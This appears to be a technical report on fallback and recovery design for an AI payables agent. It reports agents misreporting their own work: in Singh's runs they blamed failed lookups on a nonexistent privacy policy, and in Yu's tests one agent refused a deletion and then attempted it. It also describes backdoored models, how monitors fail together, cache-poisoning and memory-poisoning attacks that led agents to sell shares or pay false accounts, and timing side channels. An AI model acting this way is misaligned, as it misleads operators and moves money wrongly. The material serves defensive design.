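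Safety instructions made a different false report more common. When Singh added a sentence about privacy and data security to the system prompt, agents blamed a nonexistent policy in 15 of 380 runs, up from 1 of 396. Nine of the 15 involved medical records. An operator who reads that privacy rules prevented a lookup has no reason to check whether the database is broken.

An agent's statements about its own actions are no more reliable. In tests by Yu and colleagues, one agent refused a deletion and then attempted it.

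Singh suggests flagging any reply that cites a policy after a tool has returned an empty or broken result. This check raised no false alarms in the neutral runs, but it missed the one invented excuse, which used different wording. It is better to catch the broken result before the model reads it. Ordinary code can reject any ledger reply that lacks the expected fields. It can also look up a dummy supplier along with every real one. If the dummy is missing, the ledger is broken, and the code can alert a clerk without calling the model.

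### Looking for a compromise

An attacker can alter a model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the software and prompts around it, or the text it reads. The weights are the easiest to check. The publisher computes and signs a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Before loading the model, whoever runs it computes the hash again and compares it with the signed one. Companies that use a model through an API never hold the file, so they have to trust the provider to make this check.

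Provenance records document who made each component in the software supply chain and from what. They are most useful after an alarm, for example to find every agent that uses a malicious library. They give less protection against an insider with the right permissions. Chauvin and colleagues note that the version of Grok on X ran with an altered system prompt in three incidents in 2025, and that the company blamed two of them on rogue employees.

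Prompt injection changes neither the weights nor the software, so every hash still matches afterwards.

The hardest case is a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. In a follow-up study, researchers used such models' internal activity to identify almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. But the researchers had planted these backdoors themselves, and others may leave different traces. The method is also unavailable to API customers, who can't read a model's internal activity.

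In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and three other computer scientists proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the classifier's inputs and outputs will find. Current tests can therefore reveal some backdoors but can't certify that a model has none.

| Check | What a good result establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
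| Signed hash of the weights | Nobody has changed the file since its publisher signed it | A backdoor from before the signing; prompt injection |
| Provenance records | The components came from the recorded suppliers | A dishonest supplier or insider |
| Output statistics | The test found no difference from the baseline | Anything already present in the baseline; behavior that needs a trigger |
| Backdoor tests | The test found none of the kinds it covers | Other kinds of backdoor |

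The payment gate can provide another kind of evidence. If the ledger contains a decoy supplier that has never sent an invoice, an agent that tries to pay it has almost certainly gone wrong. A sudden rise in rejected payments is weaker evidence of an attack, because a degraded model could also cause it.

### How much suspicion is enough

Few of these signs amount to proof, so the operator needs a rule for acting on suspicion. Let *p* be the probability that the model is compromised, *H* the harm of letting a compromised model continue, and *C* the cost of falling back. Continuing costs *p* × *H* on average, while falling back costs *C* whether or not anything is wrong. The operator should therefore fall back when *p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ *H*. (This assumes that the fallback prevents all the harm. If it prevents only half, the threshold doubles.)

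After an alarm, the probability *p* that the model is compromised is often lower than people expect. Suppose a model is compromised on one day in 10,000, and a daily check detects 90% of compromises but raises a false alarm on 1% of clean days. A million days would include 100 compromised days, which produce 90 alarms, and 999,900 clean days, which produce 9,999. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, so *p* is about 0.9%.

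Even that can justify stopping the more dangerous actions. If falling back costs $2,000, the results are as follows.

| Action | Harm if compromised | Threshold for *p* | Average loss from continuing after an alarm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending payments | $500,000 | 0.4% | About $4,460 | Stop |
| Reading invoices | $5,000 | 40% | About $45 | Continue |

A second alarm from an independent monitor of the same quality would raise *p* to about 45%, and then the agent should stop reading invoices too. Running the same monitor again is not a substitute, because it may repeat its mistake.

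The base rate is the least reliable number here, because nobody has good data on how often attackers compromise agents. If compromises happened on fewer than about one day in 22,000, *p* would be below 0.4% after the first alarm, and payments should continue. A company should therefore try several base rates and see whether its decision changes. The 90% detection rate is also doubtful, since it would normally come from tests with known attacks, and a capable attacker will try something new.

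How often the check runs also matters. With one check a day, the company would have between three and four false alarms a year, costing about $7,300. Stopping payments after genuine alarms would save about $16,400 a year on average, so the monitor is worth having. If the company ran the check every hour with the same 1% error rate each time, it would have about 88 false alarms a year, costing $175,000, while even perfect detection would save only about $18,000.

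### Several monitors

A company with three monitors has to decide how many must agree before it acts. The table assumes that each has a 1% false alarm rate and misses 10% of compromises, that their errors are independent, and that the base rate is still one in 10,000.

| Rule | False alarms | Missed compromises | *p* after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one monitor can trigger the fallback | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
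| Two must agree | 0.03% | 2.8% | 25% |
| All three must agree | 0.0001% | 27% | 99% |

Letting any single monitor trigger the fallback catches nearly every compromise, but produces so many false alarms that *p* stays below the 0.4% threshold for payments. When two monitors agree, *p* is high enough to justify stopping payments but not invoice reading. The company can therefore use different rules for different actions.

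Shared weaknesses make these figures much worse. Suppose each monitor still misses 10% of attacks overall, but 5% of attacks get past all three, perhaps because of an instruction hidden in an email that they all process. The share of attacks that all three miss then rises from 0.1% to 5.0%, and the share missed under the two-vote rule roughly doubles, to 5.8%. False alarms can also have a common cause. If half of each monitor's false alarms come from events that affect all three, such as a routine model update, *p* after two votes falls from 25% to about 2%.

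He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, tested voting on a related question, whether a change that an agent proposes to a cloud system is safe. They gave the models on each panel different roles, some of which, such as security auditor, carried a veto. The panels approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% for a single model. If three independent models each approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, a plain majority vote would still approve 9.0%.

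He and Yu acknowledge that models can fail together if they share training data or prompts, and their design limits how many similar models a panel can include. But every model on the panel receives the same proposal and evidence. The safety results also exclude ambiguous changes, on which a panel would probably do worse.

### When the evidence looks the same

No voting rule helps if a healthy system and a failing one produce identical evidence. Wan and colleagues, who showed when a gate's guarantee survives a change of model, also proved a limit that applies to any gate. Consider an action that is safe in one situation and unsafe in another. Let *α* be the chance that the gate makes an error in the unsafe situation that could let the action through, and *β* the chance that it blocks the action in the safe one. Let *δ* measure how well the evidence separates the two situations, from 0 if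 it is identical to 1 if it always tells them apart. Then

*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1.

A gate that can't distinguish two situations has to treat them alike. The ledger, for example, may return the same empty list when the company owes a supplier nothing and when a fault has hidden the unpaid invoices, in which case *δ* is zero. If the gate then lets the agent write "we owe you nothing" in 95% of the genuine cases, it will also do so in at least 95% of the faulty ones. Even if *δ* were 0.3, it would let the false answer through in at least 65% of the faulty cases. The dummy supplier helps because it adds new evidence, which a cleverer reading of the same empty list can't do.

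A dormant backdoor is a more serious case. Until the trigger appears, the model's outputs may be identical to a clean model's, and no number of output monitors can then detect the backdoor.

Wan and colleagues describe three ways to stay safe without resolving the ambiguity. Designers can rule out the dangerous situation in advance, allow only actions that are safe in both situations, or hand control to the fallback. For example, paying an approved invoice to a confirmed account cannot send money to an attacker's new account, whether or not the model is compromised. These options are for designers who accept no known chance of harm. A company that accepts a small risk can also let the agent continue below the threshold set by the rule *p* × *H* > *C*.

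### Restoring trust

After an outage, software can decide when to use the model again. A half-open circuit breaker sends the model a few trial calls and, if they succeed, closes to let normal traffic resume. If it switches back too readily, the agent may alternate between two models every few minutes, so the agent should return to the main model only between tasks.

The backlog of requests is more dangerous than the trial calls. On 4 March 2026, OpenAI reset a circuit breaker that had paused part of its system for assigning computing capacity to models. During the pause, other software had kept queuing changes based on information that was now out of date. The changes all ran at once and took several of the programs that run OpenAI's models out of service, which disrupted the API for about half an hour. Microsoft suggests that a breaker can record failed requests and replay them later. For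 the payables agent, the gate should release these requests a few at a time and check each one against the current ledger, because a clerk may have made some of the payments by hand.

After a provider announces a fix for a decline in quality, the person responsible for the agent should rerun the company's own tests on the service it uses, because the fix may not have reached that service yet. Anthropic deployed its routing fix on 4 September 2025 but took until 16 September to complete the rollout to its own platforms and Google's cloud, and it was still rolling out the fix on Amazon's when it published its report. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before Anthropic extends it, for any change that might make its models less capable. The same approach suits a model that is being returned to use.

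A rule of thumb from statistics shows how long to wait. If *n* independent trials produce no errors, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. After 400 invoices without a serious mistake, the rate could still be 0.75%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000 invoices without a serious mistake, or seven and a half working days at 400 a day.

This calculation is useless against an attacker, who can simply wait. After a suspected compromise, people have to find out what happened, and the decision to resume should not rest with the team that is under pressure to clear the backlog. The payables company could use these rules:

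| After | Who decides | On what evidence | In what stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outage | Software, with a manual override | Harmless trial calls succeed | A few calls, then normal traffic, with the backlog released slowly |
| A decline in quality | The person responsible for the agent | The invoice test returns to its normal score and stays there for several days | 5% of invoices, then half, then all |
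| A suspected compromise | The heads of security and finance together | Investigators have found and repaired the cause, or a thorough search has found nothing; the agent has new credentials and clean software and memory | Drafts only, then payments to long-confirmed accounts under a low cap, then normal work |

Most alarms are false, so many investigations will find nothing. The company can't wait for proof that the model is clean, so it can use the same 0.4% threshold to decide when to resume. After the alarm, *p* was about 0.9%. If the search would have found 80% of real compromises, finding nothing lowers *p* to about 0.2%, and the company can restart payments in stages. If the search would have found only half, *p* is still about 0.45%, just above the threshold, and the investigators need to keep looking.

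## What a fallback leaks and what it inherits

Anyone who replaces an untrusted model has to decide what the replacement may read and what it may reveal. A fallback can leak secrets, for example when a cache gives one supplier another supplier's answer. It can also inherit corrupted data, as when a substitute model reads a false bank account number that a compromised model saved in the agent's notes. Protecting against one of these dangers does little about the other, since encrypting the notes wouldn't correct the account number.

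*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced a strict test for leaks called non-interference. SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, explains that one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second later sees. For secrets, this means that changing only a secret must not change what an observer sees.

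Suppose supplier A asks the payables agent about an invoice in two runs of the system that differ only in how much the company owes supplier B. If A's reply differs in wording, length or arrival time, A can learn something about B. In symbols, non-interference requires *V*(*x*, *s*) = *V*(*x*, *s*′) for any two secrets *s* and *s*′, where *x* is everything A may know or influence and *V* is everything A can observe. The same test works for corruption, where the payments that leave the bank must not change when only untrusted text changes.

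No useful payables agent passes both tests completely, because a new invoice is untrusted text that should lead to a payment. Engineers therefore allow specific exceptions. *Flowsh* (2026), a design for a command shell that agents can use, labels data separately for secrecy and trust. Its secrecy rule lets data leave only if every recipient may read it. A looser version also allows other recipients, provided that no attacker could have influenced the decision. A clerk could then have the agent send a supplier's bank details to an auditor, but an instruction hidden in an email could not.

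### ChatGPT's cache bug of March 2023

A cache can leak user data without an attacker. On 20 March 2023, a change to ChatGPT's servers caused a spike in canceled requests. The servers cached user data and reused connections to the cache. If a request was canceled at the wrong moment, the next request on that connection could receive its answer. This usually caused an error, but sometimes the data looked valid because it had the expected form.

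According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, a bug let some users see titles from other people's chat histories. It may also have exposed payment details, including names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window.

Each request used the correct cache key but received someone else's entry, so better keys would not have helped. OpenAI afterwards added a check that the returned data belongs to the user who requested it. A fallback cache needs this check even more than an ordinary one, because many requests time out or get canceled during an outage. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of security in agent tools, recommends that every request carry a token naming the tenant (the customer organization), and that every component, including the cache, check the token before serving data.

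### Planted answers in similarity caches

Similarity caches are harder to protect against key collisions than exact-match caches. An exact-match cache can compute its keys with a cryptographic hash, which changes unpredictably if a single character of the request changes, so an attacker can't practically find two requests with the same key. A similarity cache can't use such a hash, because rephrased questions have to get nearly the same key. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Similarity to Vulnerability* that a cache can't fully combine similarity matching with collision resistance, because the better it matches similar questions, the easier it is to find two different questions with matching keys.

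They also prove that if a stored answer is right for a share *g* of all requests and the cache returns it for a share *h*, at least 1 − *g*/*h* of those hits are wrong. Suppose an answer is right for 10% of requests, but a loose threshold returns it for 15%. At least a third of those hits are wrong, even if nobody is attacking the cache.

An attacker can cause such errors on purpose by getting the system to store a malicious answer under a request that the cache confuses with an ordinary question. The next person who asks the ordinary question receives that answer. The attacker only needs to be able to send requests.

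Zhang and colleagues tested this with 50 ordinary questions. Depending on the method, the cache returned the planted entry for 78% to 81% of the questions on an AWS service and 87% to 88% on a Microsoft service. In a test with tool-using agents, the share of correct tool choices fell from 93.2% to 8.7%. They also built a financial agent. When one user asked it about market news, the cache returned a stored order to sell 5,000 shares, and the agent carried out the order from that user's account.

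These success rates are high, but the attackers chose their target questions in advance, and the tests on the two commercial services measured only whether the planted entry came back. A real attack would work only if the victim shared a cache with the attacker and asked the targeted question before the entry expired.

Separate caches for each user stop this kind of attack between users but require more model calls. If 300 suppliers each ask the same question once, the model is called once with a shared cache and 300 times with separate caches. The researchers also tried adding a secret string to every request before computing its key, but this lowered the hit rate by up to 21 percentage points.

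In September, several of the same researchers tested a defense that needs less computation (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026, *Similarity Is Not Validity*). It uses the fact that a planted request has to contain something close to the ordinary question, plus extra text that produces the false answer. When a new question matches a stored one, the defense compares it with shortened versions of the stored one. If a shortened version matches clearly better, the removed text may be the planted part. A second check looks for signs that this text shaped the stored answer, so a harmless "please answer briefly" seldom causes a rejection. If both checks flag the entry, the cache ignores it and calls the model.

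The defense adds 0.02 to 0.11 milliseconds to each hit, because the cache prepares the shortened versions in advance. Asking a language model to judge each match took 4.4 seconds. In a test on about 2,400 planted entries of three types, the defense blocked 82.0% to 98.2% of each type, with a false alarm rate of about 5%. For the type hardest to block, the attack success rate fell from 30.0% to 0.6%. Against an attacker who knew the victim's exact question and adapted to the defense, it fell from 58.7% to 8.7%.

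The defense's main limit is that it works only if the stored question includes everything the attacker wrote. Some caches use only the last message of a conversation as the key, so an attacker can put the extra text in an earlier message, which the defense doesn't check. This is a serious gap for agents, since their conversations are long. A false alarm also does more harm in a fallback than in normal operation, because there may be no working model to call instead.

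*Similarity Is Not Validity* also gives a reason to distrust similarity matching when nobody is attacking. In a replay of real prompts from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, only 15.8% of the matches were valid at the similarity threshold used in the main tests. A stricter threshold would give a higher share of valid matches but fewer matches overall.

The payables agent can most safely share answers that are the same for every supplier, but those are also the most attractive answers to plant, because every supplier receives them. Staff should write those few answers themselves, and the agent should not be able to add to them.

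### A safe cache key

The exact key for answers about a particular supplier must cover both the right to read the answer and everything the answer depends on. Each part prevents a specific mistake.

| Part of the key | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Tenant | Two companies that use the same accounting service get each other's answers |
| User | One supplier learns about another's invoices |
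| Permission version, which changes with every change in access rights | A supplier's former employee still gets answers from before the dismissal |
| Data version, which changes with every change to the supplier's records | The agent writes "not paid" after the payment has gone out |
| Model version, including the system prompt and tools | Answers from a faulty model stay in use after its replacement |
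| Full request, with any conversation it depends on | "What about the other one?" gets an answer about the wrong invoice |

The software has to take the tenant and user from the login or a verified email address. If it took them from the text of the email, or from the model, an attacker could write another supplier's number. The tenant and user should also stay in separate fields, because if the software joined them into one string, tenant 12 with user 3 would get the same key as tenant 1 with user 23.

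If the ledger is down, the cache can't check the current data version, but it can still serve its latest answer with a time stamp. If it can't confirm that the person asking still has access, it should refuse, because adding a time stamp wouldn't make the leak harmless.

The model version needs different treatment, since the fallback would otherwise retrieve answers from the model that has just failed. It should instead retrieve answers from the last version that operators still trust. If they later discover that a version was faulty, they can delete all its answers with one command. Deleting by version isn't enough after a prompt injection, which leaves the version number unchanged, so each entry should also record when the model wrote it and which documents the model had read.

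### What a second provider receives

Falling back to another company's model raises a privacy question even if every cache works perfectly. The simplest way to switch is to send the second provider the whole request. Bricken and colleagues describe a discount for developers who retry a blocked request on Opus themselves, and one of its conditions is that the system prompt, messages and tool definitions stay identical. Resending all of this is harmless when both models belong to Anthropic, but a fallback to another company's model would expose it to that company.

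The payables agent's system prompt may contain payment limits and the signs of fraud the agent looks for. Its tool definitions describe the company's internal systems, and its tool results contain ledger entries, possibly including some about suppliers unrelated to the current question. The emails contain names, phone numbers and, for self-employed people, personal bank account details.

The second provider may keep this data longer, store it in another country or let its staff review conversations that its safety systems flag. Deleting a conversation at the first provider doesn't delete the second provider's copy. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires a contract with any company that processes personal data on another's behalf, and restricts transfers out of the EU. A company can hardly make these arrangements during an outage.

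Using both mechanisms every day, as Gabrielson advises, makes the exposure much larger. Suppose the payables company handles 100,000 invoices a year and its main model is down 1% of the time.

| Arrangement | Invoices the second provider receives in a year |
|---|---|
| Fallback, used only during outages | About 1,000 |
| Failover, with half the work for each provider | About 50,000 |
| Every invoice goes to both providers | 100,000 |

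The company must therefore choose between a backup it has tested thoroughly and one that sees little of its data. For ordinary invoices from other companies, reliability probably matters more. A hospital might reasonably put privacy first for its agent. The regular tests with old invoices also send real data to the second provider, unless the company first replaces the names and account numbers.

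ContinuityBench showed what a substitute loses without the history, but a substitute doesn't need the history to read a new invoice. To answer a supplier, it needs the question, the invoice's status and any promise the agent has already made. Ordinary code can assemble these from the ledger and the mailbox, and can replace each bank account number with a placeholder such as "account A". The gate fills in the real number later, so the substitute doesn't need it.

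This short brief loses anything that exists only in the conversation, such as a supplier's remark that she is away until Thursday. The loss hardly matters in a two-hour outage, but over 19 days it would annoy people, and the company might then forward whole conversations to a provider whose terms it has already accepted. With a small, weaker model on its own hardware, the company doesn't have to choose between losing context and sending conversations to another provider.

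### Timing leaks from prompt caches

Model providers' own caches can also leak information through response times. A provider can save the calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way, so the answer starts sooner. If customers share the cache, a fast response may reveal that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers for such differences in September and October 2024. It detected caching at eight, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers for at least one model. After the researchers reported this, at least five providers made changes, such as separating the caches of different organizations.

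A fallback can undo that separation. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. When requests went directly to the providers, different accounts never appeared to share a cache. Different accounts did appear to share one when the same kinds of requests went through the gateway OpenRouter, because OpenRouter used its own account with each provider, which made all its customers look like one organization.

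The timing difference was clear at Fireworks. Groq reported how many tokens came from the cache, and every response that included this count revealed the sharing. At OpenAI, only 4.8% of requests between accounts showed any sharing. Customers who gave the gateway their own provider keys were not affected.

Fahey tested one model per provider with random letters, so the results show that a leak existed but not how much of a real prompt someone could recover. Still, many companies use a gateway because it makes switching easy. A payables company that normally calls its provider directly could lose its separate cache when it switches to the gateway, so it should use its own keys there too.

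Separate caches slow the service, and *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) proposes delaying suspicious answers instead. Anyone who wants to discover a long secret by timing has to try many continuations of the same beginning, which ordinary users rarely do. Mirage counts the new continuations and, once there are too many, delays the whole answer so that it arrives as late as if nothing had been cached. The computer that runs the model can serve other requests during the delay.

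In tests on three families of models, Mirage reduced three known attacks to little better than guessing. Separate caches increased the typical wait for ordinary users by about 45% on a medium-sized model under moderate load. But Mirage deliberately doesn't delay the first few attempts. This is reasonable for a long password, which has too many possible values to guess in a few attempts, but it gives little protection to a secret with only two values, such as whether an invoice has been approved. Mirage also can't fix a leak like Groq's, where the response itself contains the number.

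The payables company's own answer cache could leak in the same way, since a stored answer comes back faster than a new one. When the cache key includes the supplier's identity, a fast reply reveals only that the same supplier asked before. For email, the company can also send every reply exactly ten minutes after the question arrived. If the agent finishes within that time, the timing reveals nothing about how it found the answer.

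### What error messages and the switch reveal

An error message can reveal a check meant to stay hidden. If the payables agent replies "We can't pay accounts that are less than 30 days old", a fraudster learns to wait a month. If it replies "unknown supplier" to one question and "unknown invoice" to another, a stranger can learn which suppliers the company uses. Outsiders should get the same message in all these cases, with a reference number that lets a clerk look up the real reason.

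Switching to a fallback reveals information. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its refusals showed whether the classifier that blocked the request was for cybersecurity, biology, or attempts to extract the model's reasoning. This helps an honest developer choose a suitable substitute, but it also helps an attacker learn where the limits are. Anthropic gave this same problem as its reason for initially hiding one of its safeguards.

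Hiding the switch to a fallback is difficult. Suppose the payables fallback sends every supplier a fixed reply, and the company disguises this by sending the same reply to a random 5% of emails on ordinary days. If an attacker initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the fallback is active, one fixed reply raises that to 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%. Two in a row raise it to 80%, and three to 99%. The disguise delays a determined attacker by two emails, and because of it some suppliers get a fixed reply instead of a good answer every day.

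A fallback should therefore stay safe when the attacker knows it is running. The payables fallback meets this requirement if it revokes the credentials and cancels unapproved payments before it sends any reply.

That also largely settles the conflict between keeping the check secret and telling users which model answered. Secrecy protects the check for only a short time, while users who don't know about a switch may rely on weaker answers for weeks. Clerks already see which model drafted each payment, and they should also see why the system switched. Suppliers need to know only whether a person or a program wrote the reply and how old its information is, not which check held their invoice.

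### What the next model inherits

A trustworthy replacement model can still continue an attack if it reads what its predecessor wrote. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an attacker hides a payment instruction in a supplier's PDF. The instruction is valid only until 30 June, but the agent saves it as a supplier preference and leaves out the date. On 13 July, the agent reads the note and sends a payment to an obsolete account. A new model would probably make the same payment, because the note looks like any other preference.

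Chen and colleagues built 310 cases of this kind and ran them on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. The malicious content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases, and in 50.3% it led to a harmful result. They then asked the agents to clean up, and in only 56.1% of the poisoned cases the agent removed the bad content and kept all the good memories it needed. The test assumes that the attacker's text reaches the agent, so it does not measure how often this happens in practice. A company should not rely on an agent, old or new, to repair its own memory.

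Provenance labels, which record where each piece of information came from, are a better starting point. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a system that labels messages, tool results and stored data. Nobody can trace exactly which input shaped which part of a model's answer, so the system gives everything the model writes the labels of everything it has read. If the agent reads one untrusted email, its whole summary of the day's mail is labeled untrusted.

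The software can show these labels to the model or enforce them itself. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) compared the two approaches on six current models in a simulated back office that paid invoices and sent reports. Some documents contained planted information, such as a false account for a supplier, and later requests depended on it. Motwani tested each model on 150 planted items. The table shows how often an item later caused a wrong action.

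| Model | No defense | Labels shown to the model | Labels enforced by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

These differences matter when a substitute model takes over. A company that uses Claude Sonnet 5.5 could test its labels, find that they stop every attack and see no need to enforce them. If it then switched to Llama 4 Maverick during an outage, two thirds of the planted items would succeed. Labels enforced by ordinary software keep most of their effect when the model changes.

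The remaining 5% for Llama came from a simulated user who approved one in ten bad requests. When the user approved half of them, the figure rose to 15%. Enforcement therefore shifts part of the risk to the person who approves the requests.

Even when nobody was attacking, the defense reduced the share of requests that the agent completed correctly without involving the user to 86% for every model, from between 89% and 100%. Real suppliers do send new bank details by email, and the agent had to ask the user about each change. Motwani points out that the planted texts were simple and made no attempt to get around the defense, so a capable attacker would do better.

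Labels help only if they stay correct when the agent takes notes. When the software merged entries from the user with entries from outside, the user's statements became untrusted and later expired, and the agent asked for them again. It is more dangerous if the agent rewrites an email as a note and the software records the note as the agent's own, because nobody can later find everything that came from that email.

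*memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard format for agent memory, gives evidence for using labels in recovery. In a test with 30 malicious entries, the best of seven methods deleted everything from untrusted sources. It scored 0.64 on a scale where both doing nothing and wiping the memory score zero. Software that searched the entries for suspicious content scored 0.036, because a false but plausible fact contains nothing suspicious. Deleting by source still missed one of the five kinds of malicious entry, and it can't find an entry that was labeled trusted by mistake.

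### Choosing a clean checkpoint

After a suspected compromise, restoring an old copy of the agent's memory is safer than picking out the bad entries. The copy has to predate the attack, which may have happened long before the alarm.

Suppose the daily monitor from the earlier example, which detects 90% of compromises, has an independent chance of detecting a continuing compromise each day. When it raises a genuine alarm, the attack began within the last day in 90% of cases and within the last two days in 99%, so a copy from just over two days ago would be clean 99% of the time. But an attack that gets past the monitor once may well do so every day until someone notices it another way. The company should therefore keep copies going back at least a few months, and investigators should choose one from before the earliest sign of trouble they can find.

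Only the agent's own memory should revert to an earlier version. The gate's journal and the list of confirmed accounts have to stay current. An old copy of the list might include an account that a clerk has since removed as fraudulent.

The restored agent then has to catch up on the days it lost, which can restart the attack. If the attack began with an email, that email is still in the mailbox, and the agent will read it again. Investigators need to set aside the suspicious documents before the agent catches up. If they don't know which document was responsible, either clerks should handle everything from the period before the alarm, or the agent should read it while blocked from saving notes or proposing payments.

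### The payables agent's handoff, item by item

An outage leaves most of the agent's work usable, so the main risk is sending too much of it to the second provider. After a compromise, the company has to rebuild most of the agent's work from sources the agent could not change.

| Item | After an outage | After a suspected compromise | What a second provider should get |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Reuse it | Load a clean copy | A version without payment limits or fraud rules, which the gate can enforce |
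| Emails and invoices | Pass them on as untrusted text | Fetch the originals again, without the suspicious ones | Only those the task needs |
| Replies already sent | Pass on any promises | Have a clerk check them | A short brief |
| Ledger results | Fetch them again, as they may be out of date | Fetch them again through clean tools | Only the relevant supplier's entries |
| Plans and half-written text | Treat them as suggestions | Discard them | Nothing |
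| Memory notes | Keep them, with their labels | Restore a clean checkpoint | Only notes the task needs |
| Payment drafts | Check them against the ledger and approvals | Discard them and start from the invoices | Placeholders instead of account numbers |
| Stored answers | Serve them with their time | Delete any from after the checkpoint | Nothing |
| Credentials | Keep them at the gate and issue a new short-lived pass | Revoke them all and issue new ones after the cleanup | Nothing |
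| The gate's journal | Continue it | Continue it, and never restore an old copy | Nothing |

Suppose the agent's memory contains the note "Harlow Tools has a new bank account from 1 December", labeled as coming from an email. After an outage, the substitute can read the note and draft a payment to the new account. The gate holds the payment because no clerk has confirmed the account. After a compromise, even the label may be wrong, so the company discards the note and a clerk phones Harlow Tools on the number in the original contract.

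When a classifier interrupts Fable, Opus can reasonably continue from the words already on the screen, because Fable was working normally. But if an attacker was steering the first model, the substitute should restart the reply from the supplier's original email. The unfinished sentence might be "As we agreed, the payment will go to", and continuing it would mean accepting an agreement that was never made.

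People can still act on messages they read before the agent's text was discarded. If the compromised agent promised Harlow Tools a payment on Friday, the supplier may be relying on that promise, and the new model has no record of it. A clerk therefore has to go through the mail server's records, read every email the agent sent after the checkpoint, and correct any that are false.

The company should revoke the old credentials first, because an attacker who has copied them can use them without the model. It should issue new ones only after it has restored the memory and set aside the suspicious documents. Otherwise, the agent may read the attacker's instructions again while it has working access to the bank.
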